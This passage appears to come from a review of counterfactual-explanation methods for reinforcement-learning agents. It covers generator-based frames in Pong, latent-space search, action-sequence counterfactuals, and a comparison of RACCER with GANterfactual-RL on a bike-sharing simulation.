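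Realistic changed frames can also leave an agent's shortcuts hidden. A generator trained on ordinary Pong will probably move the opponent's paddle along with the ball. If the agent's action changes, a viewer would naturally attribute this to the ball, even if the agent follows only the paddle. Moving one without the other would reveal the shortcut, but such frames are rare in normal play, so a generator required to make realistic frames is less likely to produce them.

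### Other ways to search

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, run what is essentially an attack on a compressed version of the image. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers z, and a generator G turns z back into an image. The search then repeats

z ← z + η ∇_z f(G(z))

until the model's output f reaches the target, with η as the step size. For handwritten digits, z has 64 numbers in place of 784 pixels, and the search can turn a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong. Unlike Olson and colleagues' method, this one runs the redrawn image through the model at every step, so when the search succeeds, the result does change the output. Goldwasser and Hooker tested it on digits and faces, not on games. In Pong it would depend on a generator that can reliably draw a ball one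 or two pixels wide.

Recent work on reinforcement learning has mostly moved away from images. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) look for a slightly different series of actions that would have earned more reward. They tested their method on simulated insulin dosing and on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing task, but not on Atari frames. The method shows how the agent could have acted better, but it doesn't identify what in the observation caused the agent's actions.

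*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares a version of GANterfactual-RL for non-image data with three variants of RACCER, which searches for states that the agent could reach. RACCER measures distance partly by the number of actions between two states. In a simulated bike-sharing system, all of RACCER's results were plausible, compared with 82% of GANterfactual-RL's, which sometimes broke constraints such as a station's capacity. RACCER took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, while GANterfactual-RL's trained generator took less than a millisecond.

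Gajcin and colleagues didn't test Atari games, but the approach could in principle work there, because an emulator can run the game forward from a saved state. The game itself would draw every frame, so none would have missing characters or faint patterns from a generator. But in Pong, the opponent would still follow the ball in nearly all of those frames, so the search could rarely change the position of one without the other.
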